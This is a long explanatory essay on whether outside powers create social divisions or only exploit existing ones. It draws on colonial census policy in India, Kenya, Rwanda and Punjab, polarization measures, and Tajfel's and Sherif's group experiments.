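# Can an outside power create social division, or only exploit divisions that already exist?

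## What would count as manufacturing a social division

Divide and rule is the practice of keeping control of a population by setting its groups against one another or keeping them apart. Nationalists and historians have long accused the European colonial empires of it, especially the British in India. Governments now similarly accuse rival states of using fake social media accounts, state broadcasters and paid go-betweens to turn a foreign public against itself. An outside power can plainly profit from another society's quarrels, but there is dispute over whether outsiders invent those quarrels or exploit ones that already exist.

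Both accounts were argued in London in the early 1930s, when British ministers and Indian delegates met at the Round Table Conference to negotiate India's constitution. In *Speech at the Round Table Conference*, Gandhi (1931) argued that the British had created the division. He said that Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs had lived in comparative peace before the British came, and still did in the villages. The quarrel was "coeval with the British advent", and the communities would "live together as one man" once foreign rule ended. A year earlier, in *Maulana Mohammed Ali's speech at the Fourth Plenary Session*, Ali (1930), a Muslim politician whom the British had jailed, had called the Hindu–Muslim difficulty a British creation, "but not altogether". He described a division of labour, "We divide and you rule", and attributed the Indian part in it to each community's fear of domination by the other.

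Later writers are divided in much the same way. Mamdani's *Define and Rule* traces how Britain in the late nineteenth century governed by drawing lines between settler and native, and among natives by tribe. Analysts of Russian disinformation tend to take the other view. CEPA, a think tank, holds that Russian campaigns "amplify existing social divisions", and Laura Rosenberger, then director of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, told The Cipher Brief that they exploit "divisions that already exist within a society". These writers may all be right, since a colonial government and a troll farm work very differently. But words like "sow", "stoke" and "exploit" make it unclear what each is supposed to have done.

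### Four outcomes

An outsider's effort to divide a society can end in four ways.

*Creation* means that the outsider brings about a group, or a boundary between groups, that did not exist before. For example, people in a territory become "natives" only when settlers arrive, because the term distinguishes them from the settlers.

*Activation* means that the outsider gives political importance to an existing difference that had little. The colonial border between Zambia and Malawi split both the Chewa and Tumbuka peoples. The two groups are political allies in Zambia and adversaries in Malawi, although the cultural differences between them are the same in both countries. The political scientist Daniel Posner documented this contrast in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004).

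*Amplification* means that an outsider raises hostility along a division that was already political. Senator James Lankford told a hearing covered by The Cipher Brief that when American football players knelt during the national anthem, Russian accounts pushed both "take a knee" and "boycott the NFL". The two camps already existed, and the accounts amplified the division only if they made readers angrier at the other camp.

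The remaining possibility is *no effect or backlash*. *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare*, a statistical study of former British and French colonies, found that neither communal census categories nor schooling in local languages had a general effect on later ethnic civil war. Backlash would occur if, for example, two communities learned that a pamphlet maligning them both was forged and united against the forger.

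As a rough test, an outside power created a division if, before it arrived, people could not have said which group they belonged to. It activated the division if people could have said, but their group had no bearing on whom they followed or fought. If their group already had such a bearing, the outside power can at most have amplified the division. Real cases are messier, because officials often took a loose distinction that people could cross and made it rigid. In such cases, the group names were old but the boundary was partly new, and it seems fair to say that the outside power created only the new part.

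Official recognition of communities may also have activated divisions in some places even if its average effect is zero. *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare* predicts little general effect because recognition can feed rivalry in one colony and reassure minorities in another.

### Cleavages and salience

A cleavage is a lasting division between groups in a society, such as one based on religion, language, caste or party. Political scientists don't count every difference between people as a cleavage. In *Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century*, Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues look for a social divide, antagonistic group identities that reflect it, and a struggle over policy that expresses it. Left-handed people are a minority everywhere, but they don't form a cleavage, because they don't think of themselves as a people and no party courts them. Salience is how much a group identity matters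 to people's political choices at a given time. It can rise or fall even when the underlying difference stays the same.

Most societies contain several such lines, and politics can organize around any of them. MIT News recounts that when Posner began research in Zambia in 1993, residents complained that Bemba speakers were running the government for their own benefit. The people they complained about belonged to the Bisa, Lunda or Mambwe, tribes within the larger language group, and did not call themselves Bembas. Both descriptions were true, and Posner speaks of "nested identities". In Western Europe, by contrast, class and religious lines crossed. Trade unions and Socialists appealed to voters as workers against owners, while clergy and Christian Democrats appealed to many of the same voters as believers against unbelievers.

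The European example comes from *Overcoming a conundrum in the realignment debate*, which draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to explain how groups form. They form partly from below, as people mix with some neighbours, avoid others and define themselves by the contrast. They also form from above, as politicians, journalists and priests fight over what the groups are called and who belongs to them. An outsider can join that fight fairly easily, with a census form or a slogan. Changing who lives, studies and serves beside whom takes the powers of a government, which colonial rulers had but the operator of a fake account lacks.

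Bornschier and colleagues add that political appeals resonate only on "fertile soil", among people who already share an identity or at least a worldview that could support one. If the same holds for appeals from abroad, messages alone might activate or amplify a division but would hardly create one. Their argument concerns parties and voters in present-day Western Europe, though, and may not apply to a state that could assign people to groups by law and then give out land or army posts by group.

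*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) describes a version of this dispute among scholars of ethnic conflict, between "primordialist" and "instrumental" views. If the primordialist view is right, ethnic differences are ancestral, deep and irreconcilable, so they are always salient and an outsider has nothing left to activate. The instrumental view treats ethnicity as a convenient basis for coalitions that want more power or money. Its salience would then depend on what such a coalition can win, and anyone who controls the rewards, including a foreign power, could change it. The paper's statistical evidence favours the instrumental view, though only indirectly.

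### A measure of polarization

Polarization is the degree to which a society is split into a few large groups that are far apart. For two groups the usual measure is

α(1−α)Δ

where α is one group's share of the population, 1−α is the other's, and Δ is the distance between them. Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth, in *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War*, use it in a model of rebellion with foreign sponsors. Their Δ is the alienation that members of one group feel when the other group rules them, and it depends partly on how the groups differ and partly on their history.

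The expression is a special case of a formula for any number of groups, which Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2011), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, write as

P = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ² nⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ is the population share of group i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j, which represents alienation from the other group. Squaring nᵢ represents identification with one's own group, on the assumption that people identify more strongly with a larger group. For two groups with shares α and 1−α, separated by distance Δ, the sum is α²(1−α)Δ + (1−α)²αΔ. This simplifies to α(1−α)Δ because α + (1−α) = 1.

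A country split into two equal halves has a polarization of 0.5 × 0.5 × Δ, or 0.25Δ, while a 90/10 split gives 0.9 × 0.1 × Δ, or 0.09Δ. At the same distance Δ, the evenly split country is nearly three times as polarized.

Ten equal groups, each at distance Δ from all the others, also have a polarization of 0.09Δ. Fractionalization, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups, is higher for the ten groups (0.9) than for the two halves (0.5). A ruler who split a country into ever smaller tribes would therefore raise its fractionalization and lower its polarization. That might suit the ruler well, because small groups that keep apart cannot combine against the government, but it is different from turning two halves of a nation against each other.

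An outsider can change either term. Border changes, expulsions and migration change α. Moving from a 90/10 split to 80/20 raises polarization from 0.09Δ to 0.16Δ, while moving from 60/40 to 50/50 raises it only from 0.24Δ to 0.25Δ, so moving people or borders has the largest effect where one group is much larger than the other. Policy, violence and messages change Δ, and a foreign government that can use only propaganda can change only this term. Doubling Δ doubles polarization whatever the group shares.

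The measure omits what the groups are fighting over. In the theory that Esteban and colleagues test, polarization drives conflict when the prize is something the winner imposes on everyone, such as political power or an official religion, while fractionalization matters more when the winners share the prize among themselves, as with oil money. An outsider could therefore make conflict worse without changing α or Δ, by making control of the state more valuable.

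Δ is hard to measure. Researchers could ask people how much they dislike the other group, but conflict itself increases dislike, so the answers would partly reflect the conflict they were meant to explain. Esteban and colleagues instead use the distance between languages on a family tree. Spanish and Catalan share seven branchings before they separate, while Spanish and Basque separate at the first. Fighting cannot change that tree, which makes the measure useful for predicting civil war. But a foreign power cannot change it either, and Sambanis and colleagues object to fixed measures because they cannot capture changes in salience. The measure therefore cannot detect an outsider creating a division.

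### What would have happened anyway

Saying that an outsider divided a society means comparing it with how it would have been if the outsider had stayed away, which nobody can observe. Gandhi came close to offering a test when he predicted in his speech that the quarrel between the communities would end once the British left. The British left in 1947 amid mass killing between the communities. This counts against his prediction but much less against his claim that British rule caused the quarrel, because a division can continue after the power that created it has left.

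Counts of hostile activity do not show whether an outside power has created a division, because they measure effort rather than effect. The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the EU's diplomatic service, detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, spread over some 10,500 websites and social media channels. One in four incidents involved AI tools. A country could be the target of many such incidents and end the year no more divided than it would have been without them.

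Simple comparisons between countries run into the selection problem. Outsiders intervene where division is already deep, so they may not have caused the conflict that follows. In the model by Sambanis and colleagues, the greater the distance between two groups, the smaller the subsidy a foreign sponsor needs to start a war between them. A sponsor with limited money will therefore choose groups that are already far apart. Countries with foreign meddling would then have more conflict than countries without it, even if the meddling had no effect. The same problem applies to colonial policy, since officials may have reserved legislative seats for a minority because it was already afraid.

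A common response is to compare many countries statistically while adjusting for wealth, population, past conflict and other factors. Such studies often report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio is the odds with some factor present divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that the event is less common where the factor is present. For example, Esteban and colleagues estimate that a country as polarized as Niger, but average in other respects, has about a 27% chance of civil conflict in a five-year period, against 16% for one as polarized as Germany. The odds are 27/73, or 0.37, and 16/84, or 0.19, so the odds ratio is about 1.9, even though conflict is only about 1.7 times as likely. The two figures are closer when the event is rare.

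Statistical adjustment corrects only for what researchers have measured. If officials reserved seats wherever they sensed hostility, and no dataset records what they sensed, then part of the policy's apparent effect is due to hostility that existed before it. *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare* points out that some earlier studies did not measure the policies at all and used British rule as a proxy, although colonies within one empire differed a good deal.

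Better designs use cases in which something other than the outsider's judgement decided who was affected, such as a border that diplomats drew without regard to the people living there. Chewas and Tumbukas have the same customs on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi, so custom cannot explain why they are allies in Zambia and adversaries in Malawi. Posner attributes the difference to the size of the two groups relative to each country, which in the terms used above is a matter of shares rather than distance. The trouble with borders is that they also separate much else, including parties, presidents and school systems.

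Hills can similarly help researchers isolate the effect of broadcasts. Two villages may be equally far from a transmitter, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. If the ridge affects politics in no other way, a later difference in votes or violence between the villages is the effect of the radio. Researchers have to check this assumption carefully, since hills also slow down police and armies, and villagers can carry the news over a ridge on foot.

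Researchers studying an online campaign can survey the same people before and after it, and compare those who saw the posts with those who did not. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones removes the effect of any lasting differences between the two groups. Selection can still bias the result, because people who follow angry accounts see more of the posts and may have been getting angrier anyway.

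A randomized experiment deals with selection because chance decides who receives the treatment, so any other difference between the groups is luck. But experiments are limited in scale and time. No researcher can assign a hostile neighbour to a random half of the world's countries, so experiments mostly apply mild treatments to volunteers for minutes or weeks, whereas colonial censuses and separate electorates had decades to take effect. If a week of posts changes nobody's mind, that is weak evidence about the effect of ten years of posts. Similarly, strangers who turn on each other within an hour of joining rival teams may stop being hostile within days.

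## Experiments that split people into rival groups

Social psychologists have divided people with no existing quarrel into groups and recorded what happened. These experiments are the cleanest tests of whether an outsider can create division, because the experimenters created the groups themselves. They range from giving people a group label in an answer booklet to keeping groups at a summer camp for three weeks.

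### Groups that exist only on paper

In the early 1970s Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues sorted participants into two groups at random but told them the sorting had a trivial basis. *Experiments in intergroup discrimination (Tajfel 1970)*, by Banyard and Grayson, describes a version in which the groups supposedly reflected a preference for paintings by Paul Klee or by another artist.

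Each participant then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between pairs of other people. The booklet identified these people only by code number and group, such as member 51 of group X and member 33 of group Y. The participants did not interact, had no history of hostility and could not award money to themselves. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) calls such groups "minimal".

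Participants favoured their own group anyway, and later experiments with children and adults repeated the result. Participants also cared more about beating the other group than about their own group's total. Suppose one option gives 12 pence to a member of each group, and another gives 9 to a member of the participant's own group and 4 to a member of the other. Participants tended to choose options like the second, although the first gives both groups more. They were also less generous when both recipients belonged to the other group than when both belonged to their own, although generosity would have cost their own group nothing. The favouritism persisted in a 1973 experiment in which Tajfel and Michael Billig made it explicit that the groups were assigned at random.

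In 1974, Gerard and Hoyt objected that participants might have done what they thought the experimenters expected. Someone who knows only which groups two strangers belong to may well conclude that the groups are supposed to matter. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in reports after the sessions, only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and even they did not always act on it. Tajfel added that a mere hint produced rivalry rather than, say, fair shares or a joint effort to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. Even if the objection is right, it does not explain why rivalry is so easy to trigger.

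That reply is reasonable, but participants had no other cue to weigh against the hint. They could compare the groups only on money, and they knew almost nothing about the recipients except their group. Outside the laboratory, people usually know much more about each other, and an outsider's new label has to compete with family, work, religion and party.

Favouring one's own group is also different from hostility. Parents who buy presents for their own children and not for the neighbours' children don't hate the neighbours. The booklets let participants give a stranger less money, but not insult or attack anyone, and fairness also influenced their choices. The preference for a wide gap is closer to hostility, since it left the participants' own group with less money. Even so, Tajfel's team had created only a boundary and a bias in dividing small sums, which are much milder than a feud.

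Tajfel and Turner also doubt that a label from outside is enough to make a lasting group. In their theory, people must come to see the membership as part of who they are. This does not always happen when others agree that someone belongs to a group, though Tajfel and Turner think such agreement can become a powerful cause of it in the long run.

### Three summer camps

Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-born psychologist working in the United States, wanted to study groups whose members lived together and had something to fight over. Between 1949 and 1954, he and his colleagues ran three summer camps for boys, most aged 11 or 12. Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave* describes the boys as white, Protestant, middle-class and healthy. Sherif chose similar boys so that no difference of religion, class or ethnicity could explain a conflict. The researchers posed as camp staff, with Sherif as the caretaker.

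The first camp, at Winsted in Connecticut in 1949, began with 24 boys who did not know one another. For three days they chose their own bunks, teams and friends. The staff then asked the boys who their friends were and put each boy in the half of the camp that contained fewer of his friends. About two-thirds of the friends the boys had named were now in the other half. The two halves slept in different bunkhouses, ate at different times and went on separate hikes. Each half had to solve practical problems together, such as making a meal from meat and bread that arrived in bulk.

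Within about a week the halves had become the Bull Dogs and the Red Devils, each with its own leader, customs and punishments. The staff again asked the boys to name friends from anywhere in the camp. *Ingroup and Intergroup Relations*, by Sherif and Sherif, reports that Bull Dogs now chose other Bull Dogs 88% of the time, and Red Devils chose other Red Devils 95% of the time. The tournament had not yet begun. Living apart and working together within each group had been enough to create two groups and redirect most friendships without a quarrel.

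Hostility began with the tournament, in which one group could win only if the other lost. At first the boys cheered their opponents with "who do we appreciate", but this soon became "appreci-hate". They turned against boys they had called their best friends, raided each other's cabins and hoarded green apples as ammunition. When one boy went to the other group to make peace, its members pelted him with apples, and his own group reprimanded him for going.

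At the second camp, at Middle Grove in New York in 1953, the staff also let the boys make friends before separating them, this time into Panthers and Pythons. It went badly for Sherif. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes what happened, using the staff's observation notes and interviews with former campers and staff. Boys resented losing their new friends, and both teams accused the staff of favouritism. When a winning team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, a senior counsellor called the winners "soft". As time ran short, some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. A dismayed colleague told Perry that the study was meant to be like watching a rat in a maze, where "you don't push the rat".

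A rumour spread that the camp was an experiment in which the boys were expected to fight. One boy then found a staff notebook that confirmed it, and Sherif ended the study early. It is unclear how close the groups had come to fighting. Perry mostly gives examples of good sportsmanship and anger at the staff, whereas Bazar writes that conflict was building when the boys found out. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) offers the explanation that the boys blamed the friction on the camp administration.

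The friendships formed in the first few days at Middle Grove are not enough to explain why the boys there did not fight. The staff at Winsted had also separated new friends, and those boys fought. Sherif and colleagues add that in both camps the boys' choices of friends shifted towards their new groups. The earlier friendships may still have slowed the conflict at Middle Grove or added to the boys' resentment of the staff.

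A better explanation is that the boys at Middle Grove worked out who was setting them against each other. Perry cites Billig's remark that the experimenters were a third group in Sherif's experiments. Once the Panthers and Pythons had a common grievance against that group, they had less reason to blame each other. That would make Middle Grove a case of backlash. But suspicion alone did not prevent conflict at Winsted, where a boy asked Sherif why he photographed only the disputes and the two groups still became enemies. Because the experiment failed at only one camp, nobody can separate the effect of the notebook from differences in the boys, the staff or the provocations.

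### Robbers Cave

Sherif's team removed both possible obstacles for the third camp, held at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in 1954. They dropped the initial period of friendship and chose 22 boys who had never met. The two groups travelled on separate buses, and for most of the first week neither knew that the other was there. The team also planned to keep the boys from tracing any provocation to the staff. O. J. Harvey, Sherif's graduate student, picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive and to identify more with their team.

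The groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, needed little encouragement to compete. The Rattlers resented hearing the Eagles on "their" ball field before they had even seen them. Both groups asked for a match, and the staff organized a tournament with a trophy for the winning group and a medal and a four-bladed knife for each of its members. The groups first met at a baseball game and traded insults before play started. Even so, the winners gave three cheers for the losers during the first two days of the tournament.

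Relations worsened after the Eagles lost the first tug-of-war and burned the Rattlers' flag. Sherif and colleagues write that one of the boys found matches, but Perry writes that staff supplied them for burning flags. The next morning the staff arranged for the Rattlers to finish breakfast first, so they would discover the damage before the Eagles arrived. Fistfights followed, and that night the Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin. The next day the Eagles raided the Rattlers' cabin with sticks and bats, then filled socks with rocks in case of another attack.

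The staff stopped the most dangerous fights but kept the rivalry going. They awarded points for cabin inspections and skits in a way that kept the scores close. On the last day they arranged the routes of a treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win the tournament. Two Eagles had already gone home, and Harvey told Perry that the staff feared the rest would fall apart if they lost: "So we deliberately let them win the competition." In response, the Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin again and took the prize knives, and the staff had to drag the boys apart. By then neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

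Perry's evidence undermines any claim that the staff merely watched the boys compete. By ignoring bullying, food fights and vandalism, the adults taught the boys that the camp allowed such behavior. One former camper recalled that a group of boys smashed a piano with bricks and no adult came to stop them. Such memories are decades old and come from a handful of people, but the staff's own report describes the rigged scores and the timed breakfast.

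This interference is less of a problem for the question of what outsiders can do, because the staff were the outsiders. They turned strangers into enemies within two weeks, but it is hard to know which of their actions mattered, because the prizes, separation, provocations and permissiveness all came together. Sherif ran no matching camp in which two groups lived apart without a tournament, or held a tournament under adults who enforced the usual rules.

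The hostility was also reversible. Shared meals and films did not reduce it, and the boys used them to throw food and insult each other. The staff then staged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a water shortage and a food truck that would not start. The boys went back to trading insults after the first joint effort, but they began to mix over a series of such tasks. At the end they asked to go home on the same bus, and one group spent a five-dollar prize on refreshments for both groups.

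### From a camp to a country

A government could copy parts of this method by housing and schooling people separately, or by offering seats and posts that one group can win only at another's expense. But few governments control a population as fully as Sherif's team controlled the boys. The team decided where they slept, when they ate, whom they met and what they could win. The site was isolated, parents had been asked not to visit, and no boy could realistically change sides.

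The boys were also unusually easy to divide in some ways. They had no relatives, employers or old friends in the other group. The two groups were nearly equal in size, which makes for high polarization. Sherif and Sherif also note that American boys already cared about competitive sport, which gave the experimenters a ready-made reason for two new groups to want to beat each other.

The size of the groups also matters. At Robbers Cave every Rattler knew every other Rattler and had seen the burnt flag or heard about it within minutes. Most members of a nation or religion never meet, so politicians, journalists or preachers have to persuade them that harm to some members is harm to all. These leaders have their own interests and may refuse to help an outside power. The groups at the camps had leaders too, but they were children who had held the position for a few days.

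Sherif and colleagues argue that stereotypes can outlast the relations between groups that produced them, but they took this claim from earlier research, and a three-week camp could not test it. Scientific American's *Revisiting Robbers Cave* argues that real societies are harder to reunite than boys who differed only in the arbitrary group they were assigned to. That is probably right where the groups have a history. But an arbitrary division should also be harder to impose on people who already have other strong ties and loyalties.

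## Naming and counting groups in censuses and identity cards

A colonial government could assign group labels much as Tajfel did, but to millions of people, for decades, and with land or taxes depending on the label. These labels competed with older ties, and historians disagree about how much of the division officials created and how much already existed.

### From a label to a claim

The argument that counting divides people starts from the claim that they held group identities loosely before they were counted. *Precolonial Ethnic Violence* (Verghese and Foa 2018) describes the political theorist Sudipta Kaviraj's distinction between the "fuzzy" communities of precolonial India and the "enumerated" ones that colonial data gathering produced. A weaver might identify herself by her village to one stranger, her sect to another and her trade to a third, and each answer would be correct. A census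 clerk needs one answer that fits a printed list, so if her family fits two entries, she or the clerk has to choose one.

Villagers know who lives nearby, but they need a census to learn that people with their label make up a third of the province, or that another group is growing faster. Their leaders can then use the totals to ask for a third of the school places, or to warn that rivals will soon outnumber them. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn made this argument about the Indian census. According to *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare*, he found that asking about caste made it much more salient, and that the stronger categories contributed to competition and conflict.

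Officials sometimes gave little thought to which groups they listed. *To count or not to count?* (Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley, 2022) traces the history of Kenya's list. British officials counted 47 tribes in the first census, in 1948, and thought they were recognizing groups that already existed. They took the names from tax and labour registers and yearly district returns, so the list depended on what each district officer knew. In 1962 they counted 40 tribes, kept about three-quarters of the earlier groups, and admitted that the grouping was "somewhat arbitrary in many cases". The government of independent Kenya reused the 1962 list in its 1969 census and added two Somali groups. Kenyans still commonly say that their country has 42 or more tribes, and most don't know that the number comes from the 1969 census.

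However, an official label divides a society only if people start to act on it, and counting alone gives them little reason to. In 1831, officials in Freetown, Sierra Leone, sorted the residents into Europeans, Mulattoes, colonial residents, disbanded soldiers, liberated Africans and "native strangers", but the disbanded soldiers did not become a people. Residents can also mislead the census taker, refuse to answer, or marry someone from another category.

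### How much did officials invent?

Historians who stress the invention of social divisions have their best cases in caste and tribe. Nicholas Dirks argued in 2001 that it was only under British rule that caste became a single system that seemed to explain all of Indian society. Terence Ranger wrote in 1983 that custom in precolonial African societies was "loosely defined and infinitely flexible". Leroy Vail's 1989 edited collection traced tribal identities in southern Africa to missionaries who wrote down languages and histories, local intellectuals who taught them, and chiefs and migrant workers who found the identities useful.

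Missionaries could help to make a tribe without planning to divide anyone. Drawing on the political scientist Bruce Berman, *The Colonial Creation of Tribalism in Africa(?)* (Tikumah, 2023) describes how missionaries compiled grammars and dictionaries, usually from the dialect spoken around the mission station, and taught that dialect in their schools as the language of a whole tribe. Their pupils became a literate elite who recorded the tribe's history. When colonial officials asked chiefs and elders what customary law was, these men described customs that gave themselves control over land and marriage, at the expense of women, migrants and the young.

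Some groups were new. Nobody had heard of the Luyia of Kenya until about 1935–45, according to the anthropologist Aidan Southall, whom Tikumah cites. Politically minded members of several loosely related peoples formed an association to deal with the colonial administration, and officials came to treat it as a tribe. This counts as creation, since nobody could have called themselves Luyia before. But local politicians did much of the work of creating the group, and the colonial government mainly gave them a reason to combine. Combining small groups into a larger one can raise polarization, but a ruler who wanted to fragment the population would not have chosen it.

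Ranger later softened his position. Thomas Spear, another historian of Africa, argued in 2003 that colonial rulers could not invent traditions at will, because they governed through chiefs, and a chief had influence only while his people recognized the customs he appealed to.

Tikumah asks whether colonization created Africa's tribes and answers both yes and no. He argues mainly against the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney, who held that there was no evidence of ethnic wars between Igbos and Hausas before colonial rule, only of wars over trade, religion and political expansion. Tikumah replies that people chose their victims by group, since rulers rarely enslaved members of their own tribe and raiders took cattle and slaves from outsiders. If so, tribe already mattered politically before Europeans began counting people by tribe.

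Tikumah's argument is a good reply to the idea of a harmonious past, though it rests mostly on general reasoning and examples from northern Nigeria. It also leaves open how far each group extended. Tikumah notes that colonial administrators did not create the name Yoruba but that missionaries popularized it, so a name can be old even if many of the people who now use it adopted it recently.

Hindu–Muslim division is harder to blame on the census, which the British introduced in 1871. The historian C. A. Bayly described riots between Hindus and Muslims in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, though he cautioned against reading later communal identities back into them. Verghese and Foa used a 26-volume British gazetteer to compile a list of more than 300 conflicts between Hindu and Muslim states from 1000 to 1850. From this they calculated each district's "stock" of past conflict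 and compared it with riots between 1950 and 1995.

The stock of conflict begins to predict modern riots from around 1700, before the British ruled the subcontinent. The earliest Muslim invasions do not predict them. Verghese and Foa attribute the pattern to the Marathas, a Hindu power in western India that used religious symbols to rally support against the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, who had brought back a tax on non-Muslims in 1679. The regions where the two sides fought most are now strongholds of Hindu nationalism.

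British officials had a motive to make India look violent before they arrived, so Verghese and Foa checked the gazetteer's conflicts against other sources. A bigger problem is that they compare districts with one another, while the census covered all of British India. Their data may explain why Gujarat has had more riots than other places, but if counting had raised hostility everywhere, the differences between districts could look the same. Wars between states also differ from riots between neighbours.

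Even so, the study is strong evidence against Gandhi's claim that the Hindu–Muslim quarrel began with British rule. The census could have activated that division in some districts and amplified it in others, but it did not create it. Verghese and Foa allow that caste and tribe may be different, because they see good reasons to suspect that colonial rule deeply shaped both.

### Rwanda and Burundi

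The names Hutu and Tutsi are older than Belgian rule in Rwanda, though by one common account, which Verghese and Foa quote, the two became distinct groups through "Belgian administrative fiat". Before colonial rule, Hutus and Tutsis spoke the same language, lived on the same hills and belonged to the same clans, under a Tutsi king. Tutsis had more of the cattle and the power, and most Hutus farmed. According to Tikumah, the two words were then "more or less, mere class terminology". A Hutu family that gained cattle and a powerful patron could eventually become Tutsi, and a Tutsi family that lost its cattle could become Hutu, though historians disagree about how often this happened.

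The distinction between Hutu and Tutsi was hardening before Europeans took control. King Rwabugiri, who reigned until 1895, extended the court's power over outlying regions and sent chiefs to govern them. The chiefs demanded unpaid labour from Hutu farmers but not from Tutsi herders, so in those regions being Hutu came to mean owing labour, and the distinction became political.

Germany claimed Rwanda in the 1890s, and Belgium took it over during the First World War. Many European officials and missionaries believed that the Tutsis were a separate "Hamitic" race who had come from north-east Africa and were born to rule. Acting on this theory, the Belgians replaced Hutu chiefs with Tutsis. In the early 1930s they held a census and issued identity cards that stated whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, a small third group. Children took their father's label, so a Hutu family that grew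 rich now stayed Hutu on paper.

Historians dispute the popular story that Belgian officials registered every man with ten or more cows as a Tutsi and everyone else as a Hutu. Some think that clerks mostly wrote down what people, chiefs and priests told them, which would mean that most Rwandans could already say which group they belonged to. If the clerks did count cows, they redrew the boundary by wealth and moved many people across it. Either way, the Belgians created part of the division by making the boundary hard to cross and attaching a theory of race to it.

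People then used the labels to support political claims. In 1957 a group of Hutu intellectuals published a manifesto against Tutsi dominance. They opposed removing the ethnic labels from identity papers, because without the labels nobody could document the inequality. In 1994 militias checked identity cards at roadblocks to pick out Tutsis to kill, while radio broadcasts urged them on. The cards made victims easier to find, which is different from giving anyone a reason to kill them. Rwanda's government now pursues what Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley call a policy of "ethnic amnesia" and no longer counts ethnic groups.

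Neighbouring Burundi had the same three groups and the same colonizers, who brought the same racial ideas. But it also had a princely class, the Ganwa, who ranked between the king and everyone else and counted as neither Hutu nor Tutsi. Late colonial politics was largely a contest between rival Ganwa families. The party that won the 1961 election, under Prince Louis Rwagasore, had both Hutu and Tutsi supporters. In Rwanda, by contrast, a Hutu uprising had begun in 1959, and the new parties competed mainly along ethnic lines. Belgian racial theory alone was evidently not enough to produce this ethnic competition.

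The contrast did not last. An assassin killed Rwagasore within weeks of his victory, and Hutu and Tutsi politicians split, partly because each side had watched events in Rwanda. In 1972, Burundi's Tutsi-led army killed many Hutus, probably more than 100,000. Later governments discouraged any public mention of ethnicity, yet mass killing broke out again in 1993. A comparison of two countries cannot show exactly how much the Belgians contributed, especially when each country affected the other. But Burundi's history makes it doubtful that Rwanda would have been safe if the Belgians had never printed the cards, or that a government can end a division by refusing to name it.

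### Caste and land in Punjab

In the Indian province of Punjab, the British tied a large benefit to caste from a known date, while the neighbouring princely states did not. Cassan (2015), in *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, used this difference to estimate how many people changed the caste they declared.

By the end of the nineteenth century, indebted landowners in Punjab were losing land to moneylenders. The government recruited much of the Indian army there, largely from landowning castes, and feared a rural revolt, so it passed the Punjab Alienation of Land Act, which took effect in June 1901. The Act created a category of "agricultural castes" whose members could sell or mortgage land only to one another, which left other castes almost no land to buy. New canals were turning six million acres of desert into farmland, and from 1902 the government granted plots there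 only to agricultural castes, which made the label more valuable.

In one report, officials complained of "menials that have acquired money" who were trying to register as members of agricultural tribes. Some castes applied collectively for a new designation. Moneylenders evaded the law by having a member of an agricultural caste hold the land for them.

To measure the response, Cassan (2013), in *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, the working-paper version, followed 86 groups of castes through the censuses from 1881 to 1921. This meant tracking hundreds of changes in names and classifications, since caste associations often pressed the census authorities for new names. Agricultural castes had been growing more slowly than the others before 1901, so a simple comparison of their sizes would mislead. Cassan instead compared the gap in growth rates before and after the law:

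(g_A − g_N) after 1901 − (g_A − g_N) before 1901

The agricultural castes grew by about 8 percentage points more per decade than the other castes.

Each person who switches from a non-agricultural to an agricultural caste lowers the growth of one group and raises the growth of the other. The two groups were about equal in size, so if 4% of the non-agricultural castes switch in a decade, their growth falls by 4 percentage points, the agricultural castes' growth rises by 4, and the gap changes by 8. At that rate, roughly 8% would switch over two decades. Cassan's more exact calculation gives 7.5%, or about 656,000 people by 1921.

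Plague, malaria and influenza killed millions in Punjab in these years, and they might have killed more people in some castes than in others. The princely states had the same epidemics but not the law, and when Cassan used them for comparison, the estimated effect grew to between 10 and 13 points. Migration could not explain the effect either, because it remained even on the extreme assumption that everyone who moved into British Punjab after 1901 belonged to an agricultural caste and no one who left did. People in the two sets of castes were also too similar in age for differences in births or lifespans to account for the change.

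The true number of switchers may be higher. The land authorities did not use census answers to decide who qualified, so someone who had lied to them had no material reason to repeat the lie to the census clerk.

Punjab is good evidence that people respond when a government rewards a label, but weaker evidence that counting fixes identities. The British had governed Punjab for half a century and had recorded caste there for decades, yet hundreds of thousands of people could still change their entry. Cassan also calls the result "manipulation" rather than a change of identity, because a census records only what people declare. A man who claimed a farming caste so that he could buy land may still have told his children his real one. The study also does not measure hostility between those who could buy land and those who could not.

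### Do countries that count groups have more conflict?

Lieberman and Singh (2017), in *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, collected 1,333 census questionnaires from 156 countries, dating from 1800 to 2005. Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley report that three-quarters of these asked about race, language, religion, caste, indigeneity, or tribe or ethnicity. Lieberman and Singh then tested whether countries that had asked such questions had more ethnic violence after the Second World War, adjusting for income, population, colonial history, political instability and other factors.

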